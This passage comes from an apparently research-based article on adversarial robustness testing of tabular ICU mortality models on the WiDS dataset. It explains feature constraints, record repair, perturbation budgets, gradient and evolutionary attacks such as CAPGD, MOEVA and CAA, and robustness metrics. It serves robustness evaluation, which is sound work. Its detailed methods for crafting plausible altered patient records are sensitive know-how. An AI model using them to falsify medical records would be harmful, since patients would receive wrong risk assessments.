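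Severity scores create similar dependencies. The Glasgow Coma Scale total, for example, is the sum of the eye, verbal and motor scores. APACHE uses the day's worst readings, so its heart rate value should equal either the day's lowest or highest reading.

No set of linear rules can express that last condition. Records that satisfy linear rules form a convex set, so the midpoint between two valid records is always valid too. Suppose two patients' heart rates both ranged from 60 to 120, and the APACHE value is 60 for one patient and 120 for the other. The midpoint record has an APACHE value of 90, which is neither the lowest nor the highest heart rate.

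*Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) shows the practical effect of this limitation in tests of five generators of artificial records, each with an added step that enforced linear constraints. None of the generators broke a linear constraint, but most still broke either-or constraints. On a housing dataset, one generator had a violation score of 0 for linear constraints and 100, the maximum, for either-or constraints.

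The two APACHE predicted probabilities of death in the WiDS table may be the most important inputs to constrain. If a model uses them and the search can change them freely, the search might cut the predicted risk from 0.60 to 0.20 without changing any of the measurements behind it. This could be the easiest attack on a model that relies heavily on APACHE, yet no possible change in the patient would produce it.

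A tester could recompute the APACHE probabilities after each change, but this requires the full APACHE formula and all its inputs. Keeping them fixed is simpler, but they would no longer match the altered measurements. Leaving them out of the model avoids the problem but would probably reduce performance somewhat, since the APACHE results improved Ren and colleagues' model.

### Repairing one record by hand

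This example reuses the invented 71-year-old woman with pneumonia from the first section, with a few more fields in her record. A search for changes that lower her predicted risk reduces her highest heart rate for the day, raises her lowest systolic pressure and slightly reduces her weight.

| Field | Original | After the search | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest heart rate, first hour | 112 | 112 | 108 |
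| Highest heart rate, first 24 hours | 118 | 108 | 108 |
| Lowest systolic pressure, 24 hours (mmHg) | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Lowest diastolic pressure, 24 hours (mmHg) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest mean pressure, 24 hours (mmHg) | 64 | 64 | 67 |
| Height (cm) | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| Weight (kg) | 75 | 72 | 72 |
| BMI | 27.5 | 27.5 | 26.4 |

Every lowest value in the changed record is still below the matching highest value, so the record would pass if the list had only those rules, but it breaks three other constraints.

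The highest heart rate in the first hour, 112, is now above the highest for the whole day, 108, which gives a penalty of 4. The lowest mean pressure should be at least (100 + 2 × 50) / 3, or 66.7, but is still 64. That gives a penalty of 2.7, or 0.7 with a tolerance of 2 mmHg. Her BMI should be 72 / 1.65², or 26.4, so the recorded 27.5 is 1.1 too high.

The BMI is easy to repair because its constraint is an equation. For such constraints, Simonetto and colleagues use a repair step that recomputes the dependent feature from the others. The heart rates can be repaired either by lowering the first hour's value to 108, as in the table, or by raising the day's value back to 112, which undoes part of the attack.

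Stoian and colleagues settle such choices by putting the features in order. Their method, designed for artificial records, handles one feature at a time. It works out the range allowed by the constraints and the features already settled, then moves any value outside that range to the nearest permitted one. If the day's heart rate is settled before the first hour's, the first hour's value has to fall, whereas in the reverse order the day's value has to rise to 112.

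The method also has to combine constraints before it corrects any values. Suppose the highest haemoglobin must be at least the lowest, and the lowest must be above 5. If both values are 3 and the program corrects the highest first, no constraint limits the highest on its own, so the program might leave it at 3. The lowest would then have to be both above 5 and no more than 3, which is impossible. Stoian and colleagues avoid this by deriving from the two constraints that the highest must also be above 5. If the method is set to exceed that limit by 0.1, it changes both values to 5.1.

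A repaired record is valid, but the repair may have used more of the perturbation budget or undone the attack, so both still need checking. When Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran an ordinary attack and then used a mathematical solver to repair the results, the solver either found no valid record within the budget or produced one that no longer fooled the model.

### Valid records and plausible patients

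A patient's record might show a lactate of 14 mmol/L together with normal blood pH, bicarbonate and blood pressure. Every value is within its bounds, and no constraint mentioned so far forbids the combination. An intensive care doctor would still suspect a mislabelled blood sample, because that much lactate normally makes the blood acidic. Satisfying the constraints is therefore not sufficient for a record to occur in reality, and Simonetto describes it only as a necessary condition.

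Imitating real data doesn't solve the problem either. Stoian and colleagues tested five generators that had learned the overall patterns of real tables. Without added constraints, one generator broke at least one rule in every record it produced for one dataset, and all five broke a rule in more than 95% of their records for another. A plausibility test therefore has to be used together with the constraints.

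Learning further rules from the data can make the altered records more plausible. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) does this with denial constraints, a tool from database research. A denial constraint is a list of conditions that can't all be true of a pair of records. For example, two patients can't have the same height and weight but different BMIs. A program can discover this rule by comparing rows, without being given the BMI formula. CaFA first changes a record to mislead the model, keeping to the permitted data types and ranges, and then moves the result to a nearby record that satisfies the learned constraints.

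Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a set of constraints by two measures. Soundness is the extent to which impossible records break the constraints, and completeness is the extent to which real records satisfy them. Adding constraints catches more impossible records but also rejects more real ones. The researchers found that their mined constraints balanced soundness and completeness better than those from an older method that learns rules from yes-or-no conditions.

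They also chose "soft" constraints, which a small share of the training records may break. This suits messy data, because otherwise one typing error could prevent a program from learning a correct rule. But a rule that fits 99% of the intensive care patients in WiDS still excludes about 917 people, and the test would treat records like theirs as impossible. If those people were among the sickest, they could make up more than a tenth of the 7,915 patients who died.

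The strongest evidence for CaFA comes from work on phishing, where the researchers checked whether someone could build actual web pages to match the altered records. This worked more often for CaFA's records than for those from earlier methods. Nobody can build a patient to match a record, so the closest equivalent would be to show intensive care doctors altered records mixed with real ones and ask which could belong to a patient.

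Real records can also be invalid. The 2021 framework assumes that any record made from a real object satisfies all the constraints, but a nurse who swaps two readings when entering them produces an invalid record of a real patient. Simonetto and colleagues imagine a monitoring system that quarantines any input that breaks a constraint. If a hospital has no such system, the invalid record goes straight to the model, and an attacker doesn't need to satisfy the constraints either. A test for that hospital should include invalid records, and the hospital should probably install such a system.

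### What a perturbation budget of 0.5 allows

To measure how far an attack has moved a record, Simonetto and colleagues use the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to many features. If *δ1*, *δ2* and so on are the changes to the rescaled features, an attack must satisfy

√(*δ1*² + *δ2*² + … + *δ186*²) ≤ ε

They set the budget, ε, to 0.5 for every dataset. Its size in clinical units depends on how the features are rescaled. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, as assumed in the 2021 framework, an attack can move one feature by half its range, or each of 25 features by a tenth of its range, because √(25 × 0.1²) = 0.5. The table below uses invented but realistic ranges of 160 beats per minute, 120 mmHg, 20 mmol/L and 60 mmol/L.

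| Features changed equally | Share of range | Highest heart rate | Lowest systolic pressure | Highest lactate | Lowest sodium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 25% | 40 | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| 25 | 10% | 16 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 186 | 3.7% | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

This budget allows large changes to measurements. With the same ranges, the three small changes that flipped the woman's prediction in the first section move her record only about 0.03. Her repaired record above is about 0.13 from the original, if weight has a range of 150 kg, BMI a range of 50 and mean pressure a range of 100 mmHg. *Tabular Bench* also tests budgets of 0.25, 1 and 5. A budget of 5 would let 25 features cross their entire range, so little besides the constraints would keep the altered record close to the original.

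On this scale, the same budget of ε = 0.5 rules out any change to a yes-or-no field, because changing a 0 to a 1 is a distance of 1. Switching between two categories that each have their own column is a distance of √2, or about 1.41. An attack within this budget could therefore never add a false report of dialysis, though the German transplant scandal involved that kind of lie. It could lower 25 measurements by a tenth of their ranges, which would be much harder for a doctor to arrange.

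The same budget allows different changes under other rescaling methods. If engineers divide each feature by its standard deviation, a budget of 0.5 lets a heart rate with a standard deviation of 20 move by 10 beats per minute instead of 80. On the scale from 0 to 1, the clinical meaning of ε depends on the most extreme entries in the table. If one erroneous lactate of 40 doubles the width of the lactate range from 20 to 40, the same ε allows twice as large a change in every patient's lactate. A published ε is therefore hard to interpret without the ranges.

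A sodium that drops from 140 to 110 would alarm any doctor, but a change spread over 25 features is harder to spot. The woman's highest heart rate might go from 118 to 102, her lowest systolic pressure from 88 to 100 and her highest lactate from 4.1 to 2.1. Each new value is unremarkable, so an auditor who saw only the altered row would probably accept it. A doctor who had just treated her for low blood pressure might well object, because together the new values are those of a noticeably healthier woman. If they were true, her risk of death would probably be lower too, and the model's changed prediction might be correct.

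These are guesses, because nobody seems to have asked clinicians. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that what people notice differs between fields and that researchers had not compared any proposed distance measure with human judgement. They chose the L2 norm because it is well established and works for both numbers and categories.

Ben-Tov and colleagues object that the L2 norm lets an attack alter many features at once and does not account for differences between features. Limiting only the number of altered features, however, lets each one change by any amount. CaFA's measure combines the number of altered features with the largest change, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies. This better reflects the effort of falsifying a hospital record, where each extra field may require another false entry or accomplice.

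Neither measure accounts for who can change which fields. A separate limit for each field could. For example, blood pressure could be allowed to change only by the usual difference between cuff and arterial line readings, while a reported treatment could switch freely between yes and no.

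## Searching for a record that flips the prediction

Once a tester has written down the constraints and chosen a perturbation budget, they search for a valid record within that budget that makes the model predict survival for a patient who died. They can't try every possibility, because even if each of the 186 features in WiDS could only go down, stay the same or go up by a fixed amount, there would be more than 10^88 combinations. Some searches instead use the model's own calculations to work out which changes would help, and others improve a pool of candidates by trial and error. CAA, the attack used for the WiDS results, combines both methods.

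### Following the gradient

A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its inputs. Software can therefore calculate how much a tiny increase in each feature would raise or lower the predicted risk. The full list of these rates is the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that researchers first used on images, turns the gradient into a search:

1. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For a patient who died, a common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the predicted risk of death.
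2. Change all the features at once, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The step size, *η*, controls how far the record moves.
3. If the record is now further than ε from the original, shrink all the changes by the same factor until it is exactly ε away. This is the projection. With a budget of 0.5 and a distance of 0.8, the factor is 0.625.
4. Repeat from the new record, because a neural network's gradient is different there.

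The invented 71-year-old woman with pneumonia shows what the gradient adds. Her *z* was 0.12, and the model predicts survival once *z* falls below zero. With the same invented ranges as before (160 beats per minute, 120 mmHg and 20 mmol/L), the search would make slightly more than these changes:

| Measurement | Effect on *z* of crossing the whole range | Change needed to reach *z* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
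| Highest heart rate | +3.2 | −0.7 beats per minute |
| Lowest systolic pressure | −3.6 | +0.6 mmHg |
| Highest lactate | +8.0 | −0.22 mmol/L |

Most of the effect comes from lactate, because *z* is most sensitive to it on the rescaled features. The whole change covers a distance of only 0.013. The manual changes in the first section covered a distance of 0.033 and lowered *z* by 0.23. Moving the same distance in the gradient direction would have lowered it by 0.31.

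This simple model has the same gradient everywhere, so one step is enough. In a neural network, a direction that lowers the risk at first may raise it further on, so the search takes many steps.

### Adding the constraints

PGD takes no account of constraints and can easily end on an impossible record. Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), which came with the 2021 constraint framework, subtracts the penalties for broken constraints from the loss:

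L = ℓ(*h*(*x*), *y*) − Σ penalty(*x*, *ω*)

Here *h*(*x*) is the model's prediction for record *x*, *y* is the true outcome, ℓ is the ordinary loss, and the sum covers every constraint *ω*. If a change would raise the ordinary loss by 0.3 but add 0.5 to the penalties, L would fall by 0.2, so the search would tend to avoid it. The formula gives all penalties the same weight. Unless the software rescales them, breaking a heart rate rule by 4 beats per minute counts as much as breaking a lactate rule by 4 mmol/L, though the lactate error is far larger clinically.

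CPGD hardly worked on WiDS. It lowered TabTransformer's recall from 75.5% to 75.2%, and its largest effect on any of the five networks was 3.7 percentage points. Simonetto and colleagues suspected four causes: CPGD used a fixed schedule of step sizes, didn't adjust to the search's progress, didn't check between steps whether the record was valid, and always started from the original record.

The schedule alone could explain much of the failure. In a run of ten steps, the formula makes the first step a tenth of the budget and each later step a tenth as long as the one before. If the software scales the gradient to a length of one, as is common, an attack with a budget of 0.5 would cover at most 0.056 in all ten steps, about a ninth of the budget.

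### Adaptive steps, momentum and repair

Constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD) keeps CPGD's loss and changes how the search moves. Its first step size is twice the budget, so it can cross the whole permitted region at once. The program then checks its progress at set points. In a run of ten steps, the first check comes after the third step, the second after the fifth, and the rest after every step. At each check, the program halves the step size if either of these is true:

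- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss so far hasn't improved since the last check, and the program didn't halve the step size then.

The CAPGD paper states the first rule backwards in its prose, but the inequality printed below that prose matches the version given above.

CAPGD also uses momentum, which means that each move keeps part of the previous one. If *z*ₖ₊₁ is the record that an ordinary PGD step would produce (this *z* is a whole record, not the risk score above), the new record is

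*x*ₖ₊₁ = P(*x*ₖ + 0.75(*z*ₖ₊₁ − *x*ₖ) + 0.25(*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₋₁))

where P is the projection. Suppose the last move raised a rescaled feature by 0.08 and the gradient now calls for lowering it by 0.04. The feature changes by 0.75 × (−0.04) + 0.25 × 0.08 = −0.01. Momentum therefore reduces zigzagging when the gradient keeps changing direction. This formula follows the algorithm in the paper's appendix. The version in the main text has *x*ₖ₊₁ on both sides, apparently by mistake.

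After each move, the program applies the repair step from the previous section to any feature that an equation determines. It runs the search twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. The second start helps when every small change to the original produces an invalid record.

Simonetto and colleagues tested most of these parts by removing them one at a time. The table gives percentage recall on WiDS after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

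| Version of CAPGD | TabTransformer | TabNet |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 48.0 | 10.2 |
| Without repair | 48.2 | 10.1 |
| Without the random start | 53.3 | 17.5 |
| Without the original start | 54.7 | 20.7 |
| Without adaptive steps | 64.9 | 42.3 |

The adaptive steps matter most. The two starting points also help, although part of their benefit may come from having two attempts. Repair makes no difference on WiDS, probably because the benchmark's WiDS constraints are mostly or entirely inequalities, and repair acts only on equations. On the loan data, removing repair raised TabTransformer's recall under attack from 27.1% to 38.3%. If a hospital added the BMI formula and similar equations to the WiDS constraints, repair would probably matter there too. The researchers did not test CAPGD without momentum, so its contribution is unknown.

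### Breeding altered records

MOEVA (Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack) needs only the model's predicted probabilities, whereas gradient searches need access to its internals. It is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered versions of one patient's record. In each round, it combines existing versions, makes random changes to the results and keeps the most promising versions. With the published settings, it creates 100 new versions in each of 100 rounds and keeps 200 after each round, so it tries about 10,000 altered records per patient.

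MOEVA has three objectives. It tries to lower the predicted probability of the correct class, the distance from the original record, and the total penalty for broken constraints. Adding these into a single score would require deciding how much distance is worth a given drop in risk. The algorithm instead compares versions on each objective separately, as in this invented example:

| Version | Predicted risk of death | Distance | Penalty |
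|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 4 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |

Version C has a higher risk and a greater distance than A, and the same penalty, so there is little reason to keep it. Version B breaks a constraint but has the lowest risk of the three. The program may keep B, because a small further change could make it valid. A search that immediately discarded every invalid record could not reach a valid one through B.

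MOEVA is slower than CAPGD, and which one works better depends on the data. On the botnet data, which has 360 relations between features, CAPGD flipped no predictions, while MOEVA reduced TabNet's recall from 96.1% to zero. On WiDS, CAPGD was the stronger attack against all five networks.

### CAA and the WiDS results

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA on the patients for whom CAPGD failed. CAA counts an altered record as a success only if the record is valid, the model now predicts the wrong class, and the distance from the original record is within the budget.

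For every 1,000 patients who died, TabTransformer correctly predicts 755 deaths. CAPGD flips 275 of those predictions. MOEVA then flips another 21 of the remaining 480, which leaves 459 correct, or 45.9% of the deaths.

This order saves time because the fast attack flips the easy records first. On WiDS, CAA took 49 seconds against TabTransformer, while MOEVA alone took 65. Against TabNet, CAA took 25 seconds and MOEVA 77. BF*, an older search, took almost three hours against TabNet. Simonetto and colleagues left BF* out of CAA because, across all their datasets and models, it flipped only five records that neither CAPGD nor MOEVA could.

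The five networks differ in how they select and combine features. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weighs some inputs more heavily than others. STG learns gates that switch features on or off. RLN adjusts a separate penalty for each of its internal weights, which leaves few strong connections. VIME first learns the general structure of the data, then learns to predict deaths. The table shows their AUC on unaltered records and their recall, in per cent, before and after each attack with ε = 0.5.

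| Model | AUC | Recall before attack | After CAPGD | After MOEVA alone | After CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 0.874 | 75.5 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| RLN | 0.869 | 77.5 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| VIME | 0.865 | 72.3 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
| STG | 0.866 | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| TabNet | 0.870 | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |

The networks perform almost equally well on unaltered records, with AUCs within 0.009 of each other. Under attack, STG loses about 18% of its correct predictions of death and TabNet loses 93%. A hospital that compared the two only on unaltered records would probably prefer TabNet, which has a slightly higher AUC and the highest recall of the five.

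The summary table in *Tabular Bench* gives STG's figure as 50.3% instead of 63.8%. This is probably a copying error, since 50.3% is the correct figure for VIME in the neighbouring column. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports 63.6% for STG after running CAA on the benchmark's models again. Its results for the other four networks are also within 0.2 points of the 2024 figures.

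This agreement shows that the attack gives consistent results, but it is not an independent replication, because several of the same researchers took part and they reused the same trained models. The repeated runs in the 2024 work also restarted the attack without retraining the networks, so TabNet's collapse might partly reflect one unlucky training run. The CAA paper doesn't report which fields the attack changed. If the search mostly altered the two APACHE death probabilities, the result would be weak evidence about the effect of errors in heart rate or lactate.

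### Larger budgets and longer searches

The results depend heavily on the budget. The table gives recall after CAA at four values of ε.

| Model | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 61.9 | 45.9 | 22.6 | 2.6 |
| RLN | 69.8 | 60.9 | 41.5 | 2.2 |
| VIME | 61.4 | 50.3 | 27.8 | 8.4 |
| STG | 70.3 | 63.8 | 50.2 | 7.8 |
| TabNet | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

A budget of ε = 5 is large enough for the search to turn a dying patient's record into something close to a healthy person's, so the models' near-total failure there does not count against them. The column is still a useful check on the attack, because if recall had stayed high, the most likely explanation would have been a fault in the search.

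CAA left TabNet with 1.9% recall at ε = 1 and 5.2% at ε = 5. Every record within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5, so a perfect search would never leave recall higher with the larger budget. The increase shows a weakness in the search, which missed records at ε = 5 that it had found at ε = 1.

A published recall under attack is an upper limit, because a better search might flip more predictions. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the number of CAPGD steps from 10 to 100 at ε = 0.5, TabTransformer's recall on WiDS fell from 45.9% to 42.4%. When they instead raised the number of MOEVA rounds from 100 to 1,000, it fell from 45.9% to 41.2%. STG's recall fell by about two points in each case. They changed one setting at a time, so a search with both increases might lower recall further.

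These drops are modest, but the botnet results show that a short search can badly overstate robustness. RLN's recall there was still 94.0% after 100 rounds of MOEVA, which made the model look almost impossible to fool, but it fell to 24.1% after 200 rounds and to zero after 1,000. A hospital that wants to rely on a good result should keep extending the search until recall stops falling.

### Attacks that ignore constraints

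Leaving the constraints out of the search and checking the altered records afterwards may save effort, but it usually makes a model look safer than it is. The search ends on records that flip the prediction but break a rule, so the benchmark counts them as failed attacks and keeps the original predictions. A slightly different change might have produced a valid record that also flips the prediction, but a search without the constraints doesn't favor valid records.

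On WiDS, BF* leaves TabNet with a recall of 73.1%, compared with 5.3% after CAA. BF* respects data types but not relations between features. It is also a different kind of search, so the gap doesn't come from constraints alone. *Tabular Bench* has a cleaner comparison, in which Simonetto and colleagues set attacks that ignored the constraints beside attacks that took them into account. These are the results for four networks on the phishing data:

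| Model | Recall before attack | Attack ignores constraints | Attack uses constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4 | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| TabTransformer | 93.6 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| STG | 93.3 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| TabNet | 93.4 | 29.9 | 11.0 |

Someone who relied on the attack that ignores constraints would choose RLN, which seems to lose almost nothing. Against the attack that respects constraints, RLN keeps 10.8% and STG keeps 58.0%. On the loan data, the attack that ignores constraints didn't lower the recall of any of the five standard networks, but the attack that respects them reduced RLN's recall from 68.3% to zero.

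A tester who counts invalid records as successes will instead overstate how easily a model can be fooled. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a tree-based model that classifies network traffic from four features. One of the several attacks they used, HopSkipJumpAttack, came from work on images. It changed the predicted class of 81.8% of 1,000 records, but most of the altered records were invalid. Columns that should contain only 0 or 1 held values as high as 247,739. When the researchers added a step that restored whole numbers and valid categories, the share of changed predictions fell to 42.9%.

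Their software, AURORA, gives less weight to an altered record if it is invalid or far from the original. This weighting reduces the 81.8% to 0.12% and leaves the 42.9% unchanged. AURORA also combines several measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the model scored 73 under the attacks that ignored constraints and 13 under the attacks suited to tables.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the constraints. The group that scored 13 included A2PM, an attack that the other group lacked and that produced the worst result on every measure. Recalculating the score from the published figures without A2PM gives about 56, which is still below 73, so A2PM accounts for most of the difference between the two groups. AURORA's checks are also simpler than the WiDS constraints, because they cover data types but not relations between fields.

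### Decision trees and foundation models

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the highest lactate is above 4.0. If nothing else in the tree depends on lactate, two otherwise identical patients with lactates of 4.1 and 9.0 get the same prediction, so the gradient is zero. At 4.0 the prediction jumps and the gradient doesn't exist. XGBoost adds up many such trees, but the total still consists of flat stretches and jumps, so the gradient gives CAPGD no direction to move in.

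*Tabular Bench* attacked only neural networks, even though XGBoost had the highest AUC on WiDS, at 0.887. In 2025, Djilani and colleagues attacked XGBoost and a random forest, which are both made of many decision trees. They used only MOEVA because CAPGD doesn't work on trees.

The same study attacked two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which are large neural networks that their developers trained on artificial tables. A user supplies past records with known outcomes, called the context, and the model uses them as examples to predict a new patient's outcome without further training. The researchers supplied up to 10,000 records. The table shows recall on WiDS with ε = 0.5.

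| Model | Type | Recall before attack | After CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Trees | 80.4 | 35.7 |
| Random forest | Trees | 49.3 | 11.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 70.7 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | Foundation model | 75.5 | 30.5 |

XGBoost had the highest recall before the attack and lost more than half of it. CAA could use only one of its two methods, MOEVA, against XGBoost, so the fairest comparison is with the networks' recall under MOEVA alone. Four of the five older networks had recall between 59.2% and 68.8% under that attack, which makes XGBoost easier to mislead than those four, though harder than TabNet. XGBoost may be more vulnerable than this test showed, because an attack designed for trees could use their thresholds directly to find the nearest ones to cross.

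The foundation models did no better. Someone who could change the records in their context might also alter predictions for every later patient. Djilani and colleagues assumed that the context was intact and did not test this.

### Trying the altered records on other models

As with the medical images, an attacker who can't access the hospital's model can prepare the attack on a substitute. Djilani and colleagues tested this on tables. XGBoost's recall on WiDS fell from 80.4% to 70.7% on records altered to fool RLN, and to 56.7% on records altered to fool TabICL. When TabICL or TabPFNv2 served as both substitute and target on WiDS, a substitute with only a tenth of the target's context was nearly as useful as one with all of it. Keeping its model secret therefore gives a hospital partial protection at best, although an attacker would still need a few similar records with known outcomes.

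These tests also help show whether the altered records simply describe healthier patients. If many of them did, records that flip one model's prediction should also change the other models' predictions, because all the models were trained on similar patients.

The altered records that cut TabNet's recall from 79.7% to 5.5% lowered STG's recall only from 77.6% to 77.0%, and RLN's from 77.5% to 76.0%. Most of TabNet's failures therefore seem to be peculiar to TabNet. It is less clear whether RLN's failures are peculiar to RLN, because the records that lowered its recall by 16.6 points also lowered the recall of the other four networks by between 7 and 10 points each. Some of those records may describe patients who look healthier by any standard, or the networks may make the same mistakes. Doctors would have to read the records to find out.

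### Models that read a patient's history

WiDS reduces a day of measurements to a few extremes. Other ICU models, such as those in the backdoor experiment by Joe and colleagues, take hourly measurements as input. Both kinds of search can work on hourly records too. In that experiment, they could have changed 816 cells instead of 186 features, and a change at any hour might have moved the prediction.

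Working with the full history makes some constraints unnecessary. If software calculates the daily extremes from the hourly readings after each change, the lowest value can never exceed the highest. But the list would need new limits on how fast each measurement can change, because a creatinine level can't triple in an hour and return to normal in the next.

The history also gives a better idea of how much work an attack would take. Suppose a patient's systolic readings were 96, 94, 88 and 95 mmHg. Deleting the 88 from the chart as a suspected error raises the lowest pressure to 94. That is a single edit, although in the WiDS table, which summarizes the day, a change of 6 mmHg might seem to require falsifying many entries. A nurse who believed that the cuff had slipped might delete the reading in good faith.

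## Measuring robustness when few patients die

Low mortality makes it hard to judge a model's robustness from the number of predictions an attack flips, because a model can do well on some measures by predicting survival for everyone and on others by predicting death for everyone.

### Accuracy and recall fail in opposite ways

Simonetto and colleagues trained 70 networks on WiDS. They combined the five designs from the previous section with seven versions of the training data, and trained each combination both in the standard way and with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the data during training. One of the TabNet models predicts survival for every test patient, and is 91.0% accurate because 91.0% of them survived. The standard TabNet is only 77.7% accurate, so choosing between the two by accuracy would favor the model that never identifies a dying patient.

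The benchmark's "robust accuracy" avoids this problem because it is really recall under attack. Attacking only one class makes sense for phishing, where the attacker wants a malicious page to pass as harmless and gains little from the reverse. In intensive care, attacking only one class leaves false alarms uncounted. A model that always predicts death has 100% recall under any attack.

### The collapsed TabNet

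Adversarial training appears to make TabNet much more robust. Its recall after CAA, the benchmark's combined attack, rises from 5.3% to 58.4%. The table converts the published figures into counts for 1,000 test patients, 90 of whom die. Flagged patients are those the model predicts will die.

| | Standard TabNet | Adversarially trained TabNet | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 277 | 984 | 1,000 |
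| Deaths flagged | 72 | 89 | 90 |
| False alarms | 205 | 895 | 910 |
| Deaths still flagged after the attack | 5 | 53 | 90 |
| Precision before the attack | 25.9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

The adversarially trained model flags almost every patient, which makes it a collapsed classifier (a model that assigns nearly every case to the same class). Its precision equals the death rate, so a flagged patient is no more likely to die than the average patient. Staff who followed its predictions would deal with 895 false alarms instead of 205.

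The recall of 0.750 given for this model in the table of results on unaltered records is wrong. It would mean that the model predicted 67 or 68 of the 90 deaths. Given the model's accuracy of 0.104, its precision would then be about 0.072, but the same table lists 0.090. The recall of 98.4% in two other tables is consistent with the reported accuracy and precision.

By my count of the published results, 15 of the 70 WiDS models collapsed. Fourteen flag everyone or nearly everyone, and one flags nobody. Ten of the 15 have a robust accuracy of exactly 100%. If all 70 were ranked by robust accuracy, the top eleven would be collapsed models, ahead of an STG model with 73.8%.

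A collapsed model can still score low, however. One TabNet predicts death for every patient in the test set, but under attack it still flags only 37.4% of the deaths, because the search found altered records for which it predicts survival.

Simonetto and colleagues disclose all of this. They publish precision, recall and other measures for every model, and leave collapsed models out of their main figures. They discuss the collapse in an appendix, where they compare artificial loan records from a generator that led to collapse with records from two that didn't. Neither statistical tests nor a classifier trained to tell the generators apart revealed an obvious cause.

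On WiDS, the collapse may be related to network design, since twelve of the 15 collapsed models are TabNets and no TabTransformer or STG collapsed. The twelve TabNets have AUCs between 0.835 and 0.866, so they still rank patients by risk about as well as the working models. Their main fault seems to be that almost all their predicted risks fall on one side of the threshold. Simonetto and colleagues tuned their models for AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, so tuning would not have filtered these models out.

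A different threshold might make such a TabNet usable, but its robustness would need testing again. Changing the threshold would not help the other three collapsed models, an RLN and two VIMEs, because their AUCs of 0.425 and 0.482 are slightly worse than guessing.

### How the threshold changes robust accuracy

An attack succeeds when it pushes the predicted risk below the threshold, so a lower threshold makes the attack harder. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.60 (*z* = 0.41), the attack has to lower *z* by 0.41 if the threshold is 0.5, and by 1.79 if it is 0.2. A hospital could therefore raise any model's robust accuracy by lowering the threshold, without changing the network, but it would get more false alarms.

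This makes the results for STG hard to interpret. Adversarial training lowered its recall on unaltered records from 77.6% to 62.7%, and its recall under attack from 63.8% to 45.2%. However, its AUC barely changed, from 0.866 to 0.865, and its precision rose from 26.0% to 38.1%, so the model ranks patients about as well as before but flags far fewer of them.

Two other versions of the training data allow a fairer comparison. Cutmix creates extra records by combining half the features of one patient with half the features of another who had the same outcome. CTGAN, a neural network, generates artificial records. The counts are again for 1,000 patients with 90 deaths.

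| STG version | AUC | Patients flagged | Deaths flagged | Still flagged after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.866 | 269 | 70 | 57 |
| Adversarial | 0.865 | 148 | 56 | 41 |
| Standard, Cutmix | 0.863 | 128 | 51 | 35 |
| Adversarial, Cutmix | 0.851 | 126 | 48 | 37 |
| Standard, CTGAN | 0.852 | 432 | 79 | 64 |
| Adversarial, CTGAN | 0.841 | 397 | 77 | 66 |

The two Cutmix models flag almost the same number of patients, and the adversarially trained one keeps slightly more deaths flagged under attack. The adversarially trained CTGAN model also keeps slightly more deaths flagged than its counterpart, even though it flags fewer patients. These differences are small, but they are in the opposite direction from the first pair, where one model flags nearly twice as many patients as the other. The apparent harm from adversarial training in that pair is probably mostly a threshold effect.

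The pattern also holds across all seven STG models with standard training. Their ranking by recall is the same before and after the attack. The model with the highest recall under attack has the second-lowest AUC of the seven.

Simonetto and colleagues report that recall before the attack correlates with recall after it among adversarially trained models, with a coefficient of 0.79 on WiDS. Some of that correlation probably arises because models that flag more patients have higher recall both times.

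### Measures that count false alarms

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. With TP for deaths flagged, FP for false alarms, FN for missed deaths and TN for survivors correctly left unflagged, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

An MCC of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no relation between prediction and outcome, and −1 means that every prediction is wrong. For a model that flags everyone, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. The standard TabNet has an MCC of 0.365 and the adversarially trained one 0.003, so the MCC alone would have been enough to reveal the collapse. However, it treats deaths and survivals symmetrically, so it can't reflect ward staff's view that missing a death is worse than making an unnecessary check.

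Net benefit takes that view into account. It subtracts false alarms from deaths caught, after deciding how many false alarms one caught death is worth:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. If *t* is 1/11, or about 9%, then *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/10, and ten false alarms cancel out one correctly predicted death. The table gives the result per 1,000 patients when only the records of patients who died are attacked.

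| | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TabNet | 51.5 | −15.5 |
| Adversarially trained TabNet | −0.5 | −36.5 |
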